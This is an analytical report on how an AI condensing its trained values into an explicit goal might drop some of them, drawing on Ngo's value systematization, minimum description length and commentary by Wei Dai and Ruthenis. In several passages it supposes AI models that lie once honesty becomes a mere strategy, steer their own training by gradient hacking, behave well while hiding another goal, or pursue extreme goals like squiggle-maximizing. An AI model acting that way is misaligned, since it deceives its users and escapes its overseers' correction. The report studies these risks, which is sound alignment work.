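# Which learned values survive when an AI turns them into an explicit goal

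## What it means to turn learned values into an explicit goal

Training leaves an AI system with many dispositions. A chatbot may favour doing what its user asks, telling the truth, sparing people's feelings and staying away from weapons. It may have no ranking of these and no rule for what to do when they conflict. Some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) expect more capable systems to condense their dispositions into a much shorter explicit goal that they can represent to themselves and reason from. If that happens, the goal will include some of the original dispositions and leave out others.

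Which values survive matters most for systems that are partly good after training. If the explicit goal includes honesty and restraint, a flawed system may stay tolerable as it grows more capable. Otherwise, it could behave well for a long time and then stop. Nobody has yet watched an AI go through the whole process, so the debate relies on argument, analogies with people, and experiments that each cover part of the process.

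### Learned values, explicit goals and distillation

A *learned value* is a disposition acquired in training that makes an agent favour some actions or outcomes for their own sake. An assistant that tells the truth only because lies tend to be discovered has a strategy rather than a learned value, and it can drop the strategy once lies stop being discovered.

Learned values are often *context-bound*, meaning that they act only in particular kinds of situation. Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, builds on this idea. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that certain contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts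 that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. The result is a shard that becomes active in similar situations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly describes values as a conglomerate of selectors that different contexts trigger and that are often inconsistent with one another.

An *explicit goal* is a statement or other representation of what the agent is for, which the agent can consult, reason from and pass on, for instance to a successor. It doesn't have to be English text, and it can be used during training or when the model runs. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) contrasts Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that uses a written list of principles in training, with a setup where a fixed model reads a written statement of values whenever it runs. In the second case, deleting a line from the statement doesn't change the model's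 learned dispositions.

Writing values down as a goal does not resolve the conflicts between them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a constitution containing "be helpful" and "be harmless" leaves such a conflict open, because the two clauses conflict on every request that is both useful and dangerous. It also claims that training on such a text teaches a model which answers count as compliant, but not what the text means. That distinction may be less sharp than it sounds, since a model that got every case right would be hard to fault, but the paper fairly warns that a goal's wording and the dispositions behind it can differ.

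In this report, *distillation* means condensing many learned values into an explicit goal. Engineers also use the word for training a small model on a large model's outputs.

### Value systematization

The usual starting point for thinking about distillation is *Value systematization* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He uses the term for the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo compares this to science, where physicists kept Newtonian mechanics but now treat it as a special case of general relativity. He thinks people do something similar with values. For example, someone with many separate objections to humans harming nature may come to think of himself as an environmentalist, and someone who cares about the people nearby may come to care about a much larger group.

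His clearest case is utilitarianism, the view that one ought to bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up with one value that covers most of them. A person who cared about honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is worth having only because it usually does people good, and start lying whenever a lie is useful.

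Honesty turned from a value into a strategy for her, without her ever deciding to give it up. On most days she tells the truth just as she did before, so someone who met her only on those days would not notice the change. Ngo thinks an AI could change in the same way, keeping almost the same internal representation of good behaviour but coming to treat that behaviour as a means rather than an end.

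An agent turning its learned values into an explicit goal has to balance simplicity against conservatism. *Simplicity* favours few and broad values. *Conservatism*, in a non-political sense, favours preserving the values and goals the agent already has. An agent that preserves them all will often be unable to reach a clear verdict, because two rules conflict and it has no procedure for choosing between them, or because it can't tell what counts as lying. Simplifying lets it reach verdicts, but may change its earlier values a great deal. Ngo sees utilitarians as people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. One commenter on his essay thought this was too generous, and would call utilitarianism an attempted systematization that erred much too far towards simplicity.

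Neither simplicity nor conservatism is easy to measure. Simplicity depends on what the agent already understands. In Ngo's example, it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods, whereas a concept the agent already uses to predict the world is easy to reuse in a goal. A neural network learns by small adjustments to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which by itself makes its values change slowly. But the amount the weights change is probably a poor measure of conservatism, since systematization could preserve most of an agent's goals and still change which are ends and which are means, as when the honest person becomes a utilitarian.

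Values can also get simpler by getting narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would now earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. Ngo adds that once an agent has unified all its values but one, the one left out is disproportionately complex, so discarding it makes the whole much simpler.

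Ngo acknowledges that all this is conjecture when applied to AI systems. He expects early systems to learn a mixture of values that users approve of (obedience, honesty), values that users approve of only sometimes (curiosity, gaining access to more tools) and values that users would reject if they noticed them (appearing trustworthy when trust isn't deserved). Much then depends on which values merge. Human morality combined with a habit of coordinating with other AIs might become a goal of benevolence towards other agents. Valuing emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy to them, might become a goal of gaining influence over them. Ngo also warns against relying too heavily on moral examples, since people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. AIs may also systematize less than people do.

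### Further training, or reflection

Such a change could happen in two ways. In the first, further training reshapes the values, and the agent has no say in the outcome. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, tends to find simple solutions. Engineers often strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights that training doesn't reinforce. The second is *reflection*, in which the agent reasons about its own values, including whether to change them, and then rewrites them.

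The routes can combine when a model reasons through a conflict in an unfamiliar situation and training then incorporates the conclusion into its weights. The model might even work out which new values would best summarise its current ones, intending for training to instil them. Ngo counts this as gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately steers its own training. In a milder case, the model has no such intention. If developers reward it for accurately describing what it intends before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

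A finding about how training changes values may not hold for an agent's own reflection, because the two processes take different things into account. Training affects a value only through the situations in the training data, so a disposition that those situations never trigger gets no reinforcement, however firmly the agent would defend it if asked. An agent that reflects can consider situations it has never met, and it can count the loss of a value as a drawback because it still holds that value while it deliberates. But it can weigh only the values it knows about, whereas gradient descent acts on the weights whether or not the agent could describe what they do.

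Readers of Ngo's essay disagreed over this point. One commenter accepted the account as a description of how values drift in training but rejected it for self-reflection. Ngo asked why, since people's values do seem to change this way when they reflect. The commenter replied that an AI fresh from reinforcement learning (training by reward) that suddenly gained the power to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations, without human-like guardrails. Another commenter objected to applying the account to training, arguing that the human cases come from people using their full powers of reasoning to do moral philosophy and so are no evidence about gradient descent. If both are right, the human analogy is evidence only about how human values change through reflection.

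### Regular decisions and written goals

Systematization by any of these routes can be implicit or explicit. In *implicit systematization*, an agent's decisions become more regular although nobody, including the agent, has stated a rule. In *explicit systematization*, the agent puts a goal into words, or into some other form it can consult, and bases its decisions on it.

A commenter illustrated the difference with a person whose moral rules sometimes conflict. She might reason out a procedure for such cases, or she might decide each one by feel, and each decision would add another situation in which one rule overrides another. The commenter compared deciding by feel to chess, where an expert's principles become finer, less conscious and full of exceptions. The person's decisions would become more consistent as the rule behind them became longer. Consistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence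 that an agent has a short goal, and an agent that systematizes only in this implicit way may have little need to drop any of its values.

An explicit goal may not govern behavior. Another commenter on the essay argued that a person who writes down a simplified rule as "my values" has only described their values, which remain unchanged. Someone who follows the rule against those values will probably feel bad about it. An AI's old dispositions also remain if the goal is only text that the model reads, but they may not if developers then train the model on behavior that follows the text.

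The closest experiment so far to a model writing its own goal is in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Six language models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, each began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare itself finished. In one of the 54 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been instructed to make itself happier, wrote a 269-word prompt, expanded it to 371 words, and then repeatedly cut it until only eight remained: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This final version no longer included the earlier wording about helpfulness and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four families of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety, uncertainty) that an earlier version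 of its prompt had contained.

Those eight words support only limited conclusions. The model's weights were the same throughout, and Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. In its own tests, the model found no loss of ability with eight words compared with fifty, as one would expect if its trained dispositions, rather than the prompt, had produced that ability all along. Most of the models stopped mentioning the user when told to pursue their own happiness, so helpfulness may have disappeared because of that instruction rather than the shortening.

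*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) limits the length of the goal itself. In its simulated farming economy, a language model makes each farmer's decisions according to a constitution with a maximum number of principles and of words per principle. Under the simplest constitution, farmers must return at least half of the beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. After every round, the farmers revise their constitutions based on the results, and they can weaken the principle about humans, merge it with growth aims, or replace it with practical tips. Because of the cap, useful information could push a value out. But competition selects against sharing regardless of the cap, since beer returned to humans can't be used for expansion, so the simulation can't isolate the effect of brevity.

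### An assistant with six values

An invented case helps to keep the arguments comparable. Imagine an assistant that has come out of training with the six learned values below.

| Learned value | How often it acts | Where it acts | How easy it is to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asks | In nearly every exchange | Everywhere | Easy |
| Keeping users' trust | Very often | Nearly everywhere | Easy |
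| Being honest | Very often | Wherever the assistant asserts something | Easy in outline, harder at the edges |
| Not exploiting people in distress | Seldom | Only with a vulnerable person whom it could take advantage of | Fairly easy, though distress is hard to define |
| Tact | Often | Wherever a choice of words could hurt | Hard |
| Refusing to help kill | Very rarely | Only with requests that would help someone to kill | Easy |

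The list deliberately includes values that are used often but hard to state, and others that are easy to state but rarely used. Tact is used all day but is hard to define, while the refusal to help kill takes only a few words to state and may go unused for months. Of the six values, not exploiting people in distress depends most clearly on context, since it applies only when someone is vulnerable and there is something to gain from them.

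Tact is hard to state for a reason that may apply to many values. The blog essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a single human value is spread through the mind rather than contained in one concept, plan or piece of brain. Tact seems to fit this description, since it involves timing, wording and guessing what somebody can bear to hear that day. The phrase "be tactful" is clear enough to readers who already have tact, but it would teach others very little.

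Suppose the assistant sums itself up as "do what users ask, and keep their trust". Honesty then has the same role it had for the new utilitarian, and is useful as long as lies damage trust. Researchers disagree about what summary the assistant would in fact write. Some argue that short, frequently active and easily stated values survive, because they account for most of the agent's past decisions in the fewest bits. Others argue that a capable agent would keep nearly all its values, because an agent that cares about several things has no reason to exchange them for one simpler thing. Nate Soares (2022) argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that the result depends heavily on how the agent settles its inner conflicts, so small differences in method could turn the same six values into very different goals.

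## The case that short and often-used values survive

The assistant's imagined summary, "do what users ask, and keep their trust", compresses thousands of decisions into one line. Statisticians have a theory of when a pattern in data is worth stating. If an agent summarises its decisions in roughly the way that theory recommends, we can work out which values the summary will include. But statisticians did not design the theory for values, so applying it to an AI's goal is an analogy, which holds better for some parts of the process than for others.

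### Minimum description length

The theory rests on the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), by which the best of several hypotheses about some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the term to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, began with the fact that the space needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed to have produced them. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, stressed that keeping the description short also determines how many parameters a model should have, which is useful here because the question is how many values a goal should include.

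In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates the idea with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, a regularity that allows some shortening but still leaves a lot to spell out.

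In the oldest version of MDL, a description has two parts. One states a hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D, and the best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits it takes to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Grünwald's example is a set of points on a graph. A straight line is quick to state but misses most of the points, so the second part has to list large errors. A curve through every point leaves no errors, but it needs as many coefficients as there are points. The total is smallest for a fairly simple curve that misses most points by a little.

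Bits here measure surprise. If a hypothesis gives an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/32 takes 5 bits, and a certain outcome takes none. The better a hypothesis predicts the data, the fewer bits it takes to record them.

### When a rule is worth stating

In pattern mining, the branch of MDL closest to the case of values, the hypothesis is a set of patterns or rules. Each pattern takes some bits to state and saves some bits whenever it applies. Galbrun (2020), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, works through a small grid of nine rows and six columns with 24 filled cells. Describing the filled cells one at a time takes 92.5 bits. A description that also defines patterns for items that often occur together takes 63.3 bits, including the bits needed to define the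 patterns.

Pattern-mining programs apply this test to each rule. *Seqret* (2025), a method for finding rules in sequences of events, adds a rule only if doing so significantly reduces the total size. It then deletes any rule whose removal makes the total smaller, checking the least used rules first. *The Long and the Short of It* (2019) similarly compares the space a pattern saves across all its uses with the space needed to list it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the general form of the test, which is that parameters that take more bits to describe have to shorten the data by correspondingly more.

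For an agent, the data would be its past decisions and the hypothesis would be its explicit goal. A value belongs in the goal if

N × p × b > c

where N is the number of decisions on record, p is the share of them that the value affects, b is the number of bits it saves on each of those, and c is the number of bits it takes to state. This is the *survival condition*. It favours values that act often, make a large difference when they act, and are short.

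### Six values over 10,000 decisions

The table below applies the condition to the assistant from the previous section, using a record of 10,000 decisions. All the figures are invented to illustrate the condition and are not evidence about any real system.

| Learned value | Share of decisions affected | Bits saved each time | Total bits saved | Bits to state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 40 | Kept |
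| Keeping users' trust | 0.2 | 0.3 | 600 | 60 | Kept |
| Being honest, given trust | 0.001 | 2 | 20 | 60 | Dropped |
| Not exploiting people in distress | 0.005 | 2 | 100 | 200 | Dropped |
| Tact | 0.15 | 1 | 1,500 | 3,000 | Dropped |
| Refusing to help kill | 0.0002 | 5 | 10 | 50 | Dropped |

The result is the goal the assistant wrote. It takes 100 bits to state and saves 3,600. A goal with all six values would save 5,230 bits but take 3,410 to state, so the whole description would be 1,680 bits longer than with the assistant's goal. Tact accounts for 1,500 of those extra bits.

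Tact fails because it takes so long to state, even though it affects 1,500 decisions, nearly as many as trust does. Refusing to help kill fails because it affects only 2 decisions in 10,000. It is almost as short to state as obedience, and it makes a large difference of 5 bits each time it applies, which means that a goal without it would have given the refusal a probability of only 1 in 32.

The table assumes only ten decisions for honesty, even though the assistant asserts things all day, because it counts each value's *marginal saving*, the bits that value saves once the other retained values are in place. Keeping users' trust already predicts nearly all of the assistant's honest answers. Honesty adds something only where the two values lead to different answers, for instance when a lie would please the user and nobody would ever discover it.

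A value can be dropped even if it influences behavior as often as before, because the bits it saves depend on which other values are already in the goal. Suppose honesty on its own would save 500 bits, and the assistant considers it before trust. Honesty passes easily. Trust then saves a further 120 bits and adds 60 to the goal, so it passes too. But once trust is included, deleting honesty lengthens the record by only 20 bits and shortens the goal by 60, so honesty is removed. *Keeping it Short and Simple* (2015) describes an algorithm that, after accepting a new pattern, looks for older ones whose role the new pattern has taken over.

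The order in which values are considered can also change which ones survive. If honesty alone saved 580 bits, adding trust would save only 40 more, too few to justify including it. A procedure that only adds or deletes one value at a time would stop there and keep honesty, even though replacing honesty with trust would shorten the whole description by 20 bits. Galbrun notes that there are usually far too many possible sets of patterns to search, so practical methods settle for a good set that may not be the best. An agent summarising its own values would face the same difficulty, and where two values overlap heavily, it could keep whichever it thought of first.

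In the extreme case, keeping a value saves nothing. A commenter on *Value systematization* imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing somebody in public. His desires for money and power always outweigh the thrill, so deleting it changes none of his decisions and spares him the effort of weighing it. If the thrill sometimes outweighed them, the commenter thought it would make sense to keep a version that became active only in those cases.

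### Exceptions and noise

The description still includes decisions based on a value that the goal leaves out, because MDL uses lossless codes, which preserve the data exactly. The two refusals to help kill are listed as exceptions at 5 bits each. In Rissanen's philosophy of statistics, as Grünwald presents it, *noise* means the bits that remain once a model is in place, so the refusals are noise relative to a goal of obedience and trust. They could be part of the pattern under a different goal.

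However, a list of past exceptions doesn't determine how the assistant should handle a new request. If the assistant consults only the goal from then on, its only reason to refuse is whatever the refusal does for users' trust. So the value disappears only if the agent acts from the short part of the description and sets aside the rest, along with the dispositions that produced it. MDL gives no reason to take that step, so another part of the account of distillation has to explain it.

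### Longer records, caps and a taste for brevity

The result also depends heavily on how long the record is. With the same figures, obedience passes after about 130 decisions and trust after 1,000. Tact and not exploiting people in distress both pass after 20,000, honesty after 30,000, and refusing to help kill after 50,000. With 1,000,000 decisions every value passes comfortably, and even refusing to help kill saves 1,000 bits and uses 50.

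MDL generally behaves this way. Grünwald and Roos give a formula for well-behaved statistical models in which each extra parameter adds about half of log n bits to the description, where n is the number of observations. Going from 10,000 observations to a million raises that addition from roughly 6.6 bits to 10, while the number of bits saved by capturing a real regularity grows a hundredfold. A goal isn't a model of that kind, but there is no obvious reason why its values should take much longer to state as the record grows. Grünwald describes the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, without assuming that the world is simple. As data accumulate, MDL can select increasingly complex models.

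This counts against the view that only short and frequently used values survive. Training can easily involve millions of decisions, and by this calculation all six values would survive it. An agent that reflects on a few hundred remembered cases might keep only obedience. For values to disappear when the record is long, something must limit the length of the goal or give brevity more weight than it has in MDL.

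A cap on length is the simpler possibility, and the constitutions in Chassang's farming simulation had one. Suppose the record contains a million decisions and the goal can take up at most 200 bits. Obedience, trust and honesty fit, and the remaining 40 bits are too few for the refusal to help kill. If the cap rises to 300 bits, the best choice is obedience, trust and not exploiting people in distress, which fill it exactly. This leaves out honesty, even though the goal is longer. More decisions would change neither result, because a longer record multiplies every saving by the same amount.

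The result is different if the agent prefers short goals and so counts each bit of the goal as several bits of the record. With a million decisions, the agent first drops the refusal to help kill, once that factor exceeds 20. It drops honesty at about 33, and tact and the protection of people in distress at 50. At 100 it ends up with the same two values as in the table. Grünwald and Roos show that such a preference could enter the mathematics through a *luckiness function*, which modern MDL allows and which favours some hypotheses over others before any data come in. But the theory gives no reason to favour short hypotheses by a factor of 20.

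It is also unclear where a preference for simplicity would stop. One commenter on *Value systematization* pointed out that having no values at all is simplest. In the 10,000-decision example, even obedience does not survive once the factor exceeds 75. The preference would have to be strong enough that the agent discards most of its values but weak enough that it keeps a few. Critics also doubt that a capable agent would want simplicity for its own sake.

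### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

The survival condition gives every decision equal weight, so a refusal to help someone kill counts only as much as an equally surprising choice between two greetings. An agent might instead weight decisions by their stakes. If each decision about killing counts 100 times, the saving rises from 10 bits to 1,000 and the refusal survives easily. Any weight above 5 is enough for it to survive, and a weight just above 2 would be enough for the rule about people in distress.

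In Galbrun's account, the best code minimises the sum of each symbol's weight times the length of its codeword. The weights usually stand for frequency, but they could instead stand for how bad a mistake would be. The result would then be a summary that keeps the most detail where mistakes are worst, though it would no longer be the shortest description of what the agent did.

The harder problem is where the weights come from. If the agent judges stakes only by obedience and trust, it will treat helping someone kill as serious only to the extent that it annoys users or loses their trust. If it judges stakes by all its learned values, the refusal to help kill adds to its own weight and is likely to survive. So a rare and grave value is fairly safe as long as the agent still uses it to decide what matters. Under further training, developers can set the weights themselves by changing the size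 of the penalty or including more such requests. Making these requests 100 times as common has the same effect on the calculation as giving each one 100 times the weight.

Weighting cannot help a value survive if the value never affected a recorded decision. If requests of this kind arrive independently at a rate of 2 in 10,000, about 14% of records of 10,000 decisions will contain none. For those records, the saving is zero whatever the weight.

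### Lossy compression

MDL uses only lossless codes because, as Galbrun explains, if a code could distort the data, one could not tell whether a description was shorter because it captured more of the structure or because it got more of the data wrong. *Lossy compression*, which people use for photographs and music, allows one to recover the original only approximately. An agent that keeps its explicit goal and forgets the exceptions has compressed its values lossily.

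In the standard mathematical treatment of lossy summaries, a weak component can get nothing, rather than shrinking in proportion with the rest. A weak value might likewise get no share of the goal instead of a small one. For example, someone might want to record three independent quantities that vary around zero, each following a bell curve, with variances of 16, 4 and 1. They have an average of 3 bits per observation for all three and want to minimize the sum of the squared errors.

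With no bits, the error in each quantity equals its variance. Each bit assigned to a quantity cuts its remaining error to a quarter. The first bit for the largest quantity therefore reduces its error from 16 to 4, a gain of 12. A second bit reduces it from 4 to 1, a gain of 3, and the first bit for the middle quantity also gains 3. A bit for the smallest quantity would gain only 0.75. The best use of 3 bits is thus two for the largest, one for the middle and none for the smallest, for a total error of 3. Dividing the bits in proportion to the variances gives a total error of about 3.3. The smallest quantity gets bits only when more than 3 are available, because the first 3 bring the errors in the other two down to its level.

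If distillation works like this, an agent with little room would describe its main values in finer detail before it described a weak one at all, so a system that is only slightly kind could lose its kindness. But values aren't independent quantities with bell curves, and the result depends on what counts as a good approximation. The person in the example adds up the errors, so a large improvement in one quantity can make up for neglecting another. If every error had to stay below 0.5 instead, even the smallest quantity would need at least half a bit. An agent that wanted to avoid getting any value badly wrong would therefore keep the weak ones, and an agent that weighted errors by their stakes might describe a rare but grave value in more detail than a common one.

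### Short in which language?

All these calculations take the length of each stated value as given, but that length depends on the language. Grünwald calls this a problem for the two-part version of MDL, since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Between general-purpose programming languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, which hardly matters with a lot of data. But the six values have lengths such as 40 and 60 bits, so a modest constant could reverse several of the results. Galbrun mentions that researchers who design their own codes can give long codes to patterns they don't want, which invites accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale".

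No language has enough short codewords for everything, so efficient codes give them to whatever comes up most often. In the pattern-mining scheme that Galbrun describes, the length of a pattern's codeword is −log₂ of the pattern's share of all uses. If the six values are the patterns and the decisions they affect are the uses, obedience gets a codeword of less than one bit and the refusal to help kill gets one of about 12 bits. A rarely used value therefore has two disadvantages, because it saves less and takes more bits to refer to.

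For an AI, the relevant language is presumably the set of concepts it already has, as Ngo argues in *Value systematization*. Tact takes 3,000 bits to describe if the assistant must spell out timing, wording and everything else from scratch. But if it has learned a concept of tact from predicting human conversations, the goal might only need to refer to that concept. Tact would survive if that reference took fewer than 1,500 bits.

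Ngo adds that a simpler value may not make the agent as a whole much simpler, because it may require more complicated strategies that the agent must also represent. A utilitarian, for example, has to work out what actually makes people better off. Ngo once framed this as a trade-off between simplicity and speed, reasoning that working everything out from one broad value takes longer. He later dropped this framing. An agent can store intermediate goals and reuse them over many decisions, and narrow rules can also be slow to apply, as when religious scholars debate endlessly how each rule applies to modern life.

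### Where pressure towards simplicity might come from

Since MDL by itself would keep all six values when the record is long, the case depends heavily on whether AI systems face additional pressure towards simplicity. That pressure could come from the tendencies of gradient descent, weight decay and rewards for intentions that are quick to explain. In *Value systematization*, Ngo also expects developers to add more of it deliberately, because it helps models apply their beliefs and skills to new tasks. This would make the models' values simpler as a side effect.

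The closest parallel Ngo gives is *grokking*, in which a network keeps training after its error on the training examples has stopped improving, and becomes much better at examples it has not seen. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which work better on new cases. Ngo says that if he had to sum up value systematization in a phrase, it would be "grokking values".

The parallel supports the loss of values less than it seems to. A network that groks arithmetic finds a simple rule that still gives the right answers on the training examples. A simple rule that still reproduced all the assistant's training decisions would also reproduce its refusals to help kill. Pressure toward simplicity would therefore merge values that one principle can cover and leave the others alone, unless it were strong enough to favor a simpler rule that made some errors. Weight decay might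 be that strong, since it trades accuracy against simplicity, but it acts on the size of a network's weights. A value that takes four words to state could require a large part of the network, and one that takes many words could require a small part. Ngo would prefer a measure based on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, but no such measure exists yet for values.

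Value concretization, in which values become narrower, could remove some values even without errors. If two values predict the same decisions equally well, as the desires for resources and for money do in Ngo's example, any version of MDL selects the shorter one. Ngo suggests networks might concretize values by pruning circuits they no longer use. His human examples include people who at first want a successful career but gradually come to care mostly about one particular ambition.

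Ngo's case for discarding the last value left outside a unified set, because it is disproportionately complex, fits the survival condition less well. Under MDL, a value survives if it saves more bits than it takes to state, whatever its share of the total length. Suppose the assistant merges obedience and trust into "satisfy users", at 50 bits. If honesty stays at 60 bits, it now makes up more than half of the goal. But if the merged value predicts as much as the two old ones did, honesty would still save 2,000 bits over a million decisions, so the assistant should keep it. Ngo's argument works if the agent wants an elegant goal with no leftover clause, or if the merged value happens to predict most of what the leftover value used to predict.

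The same pressure can remove bad values. An AI that behaves well only to reach a position from which it can pursue some other goal earns the same reward as one that values good behaviour for its own sake. If the hidden goal rarely affects what the AI does, Ngo thinks it may be simpler for the AI to be motivated by human values directly. In terms of the survival condition, the hidden goal takes bits to state and saves almost none. However, a process that selects only for fewer bits would also remove a moral scruple that rarely affects behaviour, for the same reason.

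### Treating misfits as errors

People seem to simplify their values more than the survival condition can explain. Some come to believe in a single moral principle despite having a lifetime of decisions behind them. In a comment on *Value systematization*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and ethics, recalled an explanation he gave in 2011 for what he called moral simplification. He proposed that when many related intuitions fit a pattern and a few do not, people follow a rule of thumb and treat the few as probable mistakes, replacing them with whatever the pattern implies.

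The rule works well for geometry. People's impressions of which shapes are bigger roughly match the mathematical concept of area, so someone who finds that a few of her impressions disagree with the calculated areas has good reason to correct them. Wei Dai suspected that people treat their moral intuitions the same way, looking for a few principles that fit their strongest intuitions and then explaining away or ignoring the rest. The rejected intuitions may then weaken or vanish.

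Someone who follows MDL has to account for every exception, so a rule for the exceptions becomes a hundred times as useful when there are a hundred times as many of them. Wei Dai's rule of thumb instead has people correct the exceptions as mistakes, which leaves nothing for a further rule to explain, however long the record is. In a million decisions the assistant would have refused about 200 times to help kill someone, but those refusals would still be only 0.02% of the total, few enough to pass for mistakes. Of the ways an agent might lose rare values, this one depends least on how much data the agent has.

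It also offers some protection that the survival condition lacks, because the principles have to fit a person's strongest intuitions. A rare intuition may therefore survive if it is strong enough. Few people would accept a principle that required them to help with a murder just because it agreed with all their other judgments. Weak intuitions that don't fit the principles are still at risk, and the person who holds them may find them hard to tell from real mistakes.

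Wei Dai used the account to explain why people end up with different moral philosophies. They may start with slightly different intuitions, or they may encounter the philosophies in a different order, accept the first one that fits well enough, and change their intuitions to match it. Either outcome is possible for honesty and trust in the earlier example for a similar reason. One reader objected that people mostly endorse simple principles in words, to win arguments and allies, and keep acting for their old, complicated reasons. Wei Dai replied that people's intuitions and actions do seem to move towards the principles they adopt. The reader agreed but thought the shift was small.

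His comment on Ngo's essay added other possible causes. People can reason explicitly only about values they have put into symbols, and human limits keep the number of symbols small. Moral philosophers may gain status by proposing simple theories, and in everyday life simple values are easier to display to others. He was unsure how any of this applies to AI. The status explanations seem to depend on human social life, but the limit on explicit reasoning might carry over in a weaker form, since a model that reasons in text can handle a much longer list of principles than a person can keep in mind.

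### How short the goal could become

In *Value systematization*, Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that a capable agent that favors simplicity would keep simplifying its goal until the goal is absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagined systems that want only to fill the world with copies of some tiny molecular pattern, or "squiggle" (the older version of the example had paperclips). Ngo describes such a system as value systematization taken to an extreme.

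One reason an agent might not come to value a universe of squiggles is that it would have to approve of the change, or at least not resist it. Its earlier versions cared about things closer to their training tasks, so such a universe would look alien and undesirable to them. If they were anywhere near as conservative as people are, they would hesitate to let their values change so much. Ngo expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people. His reason is that human brains are smaller than artificial networks can be and learn from less data, so people need simplicity more to reach a given level of ability. The need for approval matters mainly for agents that reflect on their values, because gradient descent can change values without the agent's approval.

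The other concerns what counts as simple. Even a superintelligent system would have concepts at many levels, from molecules to societies, and a goal about molecules isn't necessarily shorter than one about something larger. Maximising power or intelligence might be about as simple as a goal about molecules, and much closer to the values the system started with. Ngo thinks maximising human flourishing might be nearly as simple.

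The two-part description also supports this second point. A goal that mentions only squiggles doesn't predict how an assistant answers its users, unless one adds that the assistant behaved well in order to make squiggles later. With that addition, almost any final goal would predict the assistant's record equally well, so the choice would depend on which goal is shortest in the system's own concepts. For a system that learned its concepts largely from human writing, a goal about people could well be shorter than an exact description of a molecule.

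## The case that a capable agent would keep its values as they are

An agent that must approve any change to its values can judge the change only by the values it already has. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, thinks it therefore has no reason to simplify them. In a comment on *Value systematization*, he asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to care instead about W, a simpler value from which the other three follow.

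### Keeping the values and using the summary

If W would lead the agent to the same actions as X, Y and Z in every situation, the agent gains nothing by switching to W. Ruthenis ended his argument there, but the other possibility strengthens it. If W would sometimes lead to a different action, the agent will expect the switch to make things worse by the standards of X, Y and Z, which are the only standards it has.

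The agent can still use W when it has to think fast. Ruthenis expects it to plan this way and to check from time to time that it is still serving X, Y and Z. The assistant from the earlier sections could handle most requests by following "do what users ask, and keep their trust" and still hold all six of its values.

How well this protects a value depends on when the agent reviews its decisions. If the assistant checks one decision in a thousand at random, and granting two of 10,000 requests would help someone kill, it has a 99.8% chance of missing both. It needs a trigger that makes it check whenever a request might be deadly, and the trigger has to work even while the assistant is thinking only about obedience and trust. A shortcut like this is therefore safe only if part of each value that rarely matters stays active.

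On this view, an agent would replace its values only if it also had a drive to systematize that was strong enough to override many of its other values combined. Ruthenis once proposed an explanation of how training might produce such a drive. Early in training, a system has many habits, each of which serves the training objective only in its own context. Once the system can plan, it needs a goal, but it may have no concept of the training objective, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genetic fitness. Training might then instil a drive to work out what purpose all the habits serve and to pursue it. Ruthenis still finds this explanation plausible, but he calls it highly convoluted and no longer thinks he needs it.

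### Caring about two people by way of the economy

His newer explanation is that agents translate their values into more abstract terms. Suppose an agent cares only about whether Alice and Bob are happy, and has to choose between economic policies. It can't trace each policy's effects on two particular people, so it works out how good each state of the economy is for them on average:

u′(h) = E[u(l) | h]

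Here h is the high-level state (the economy), l is the detailed state (how Alice and Bob are doing), u is the value the agent places on the detailed state, and u′ is the value it derives for the high-level one. Suppose Alice has an 80% chance of being happy in a boom and 50% in a slump, while Bob has 70% and 40%. If each happy person counts as 1, a boom is worth 1.5 and a slump 0.9. The agent will work for a boom and may look as though it cares about everybody.

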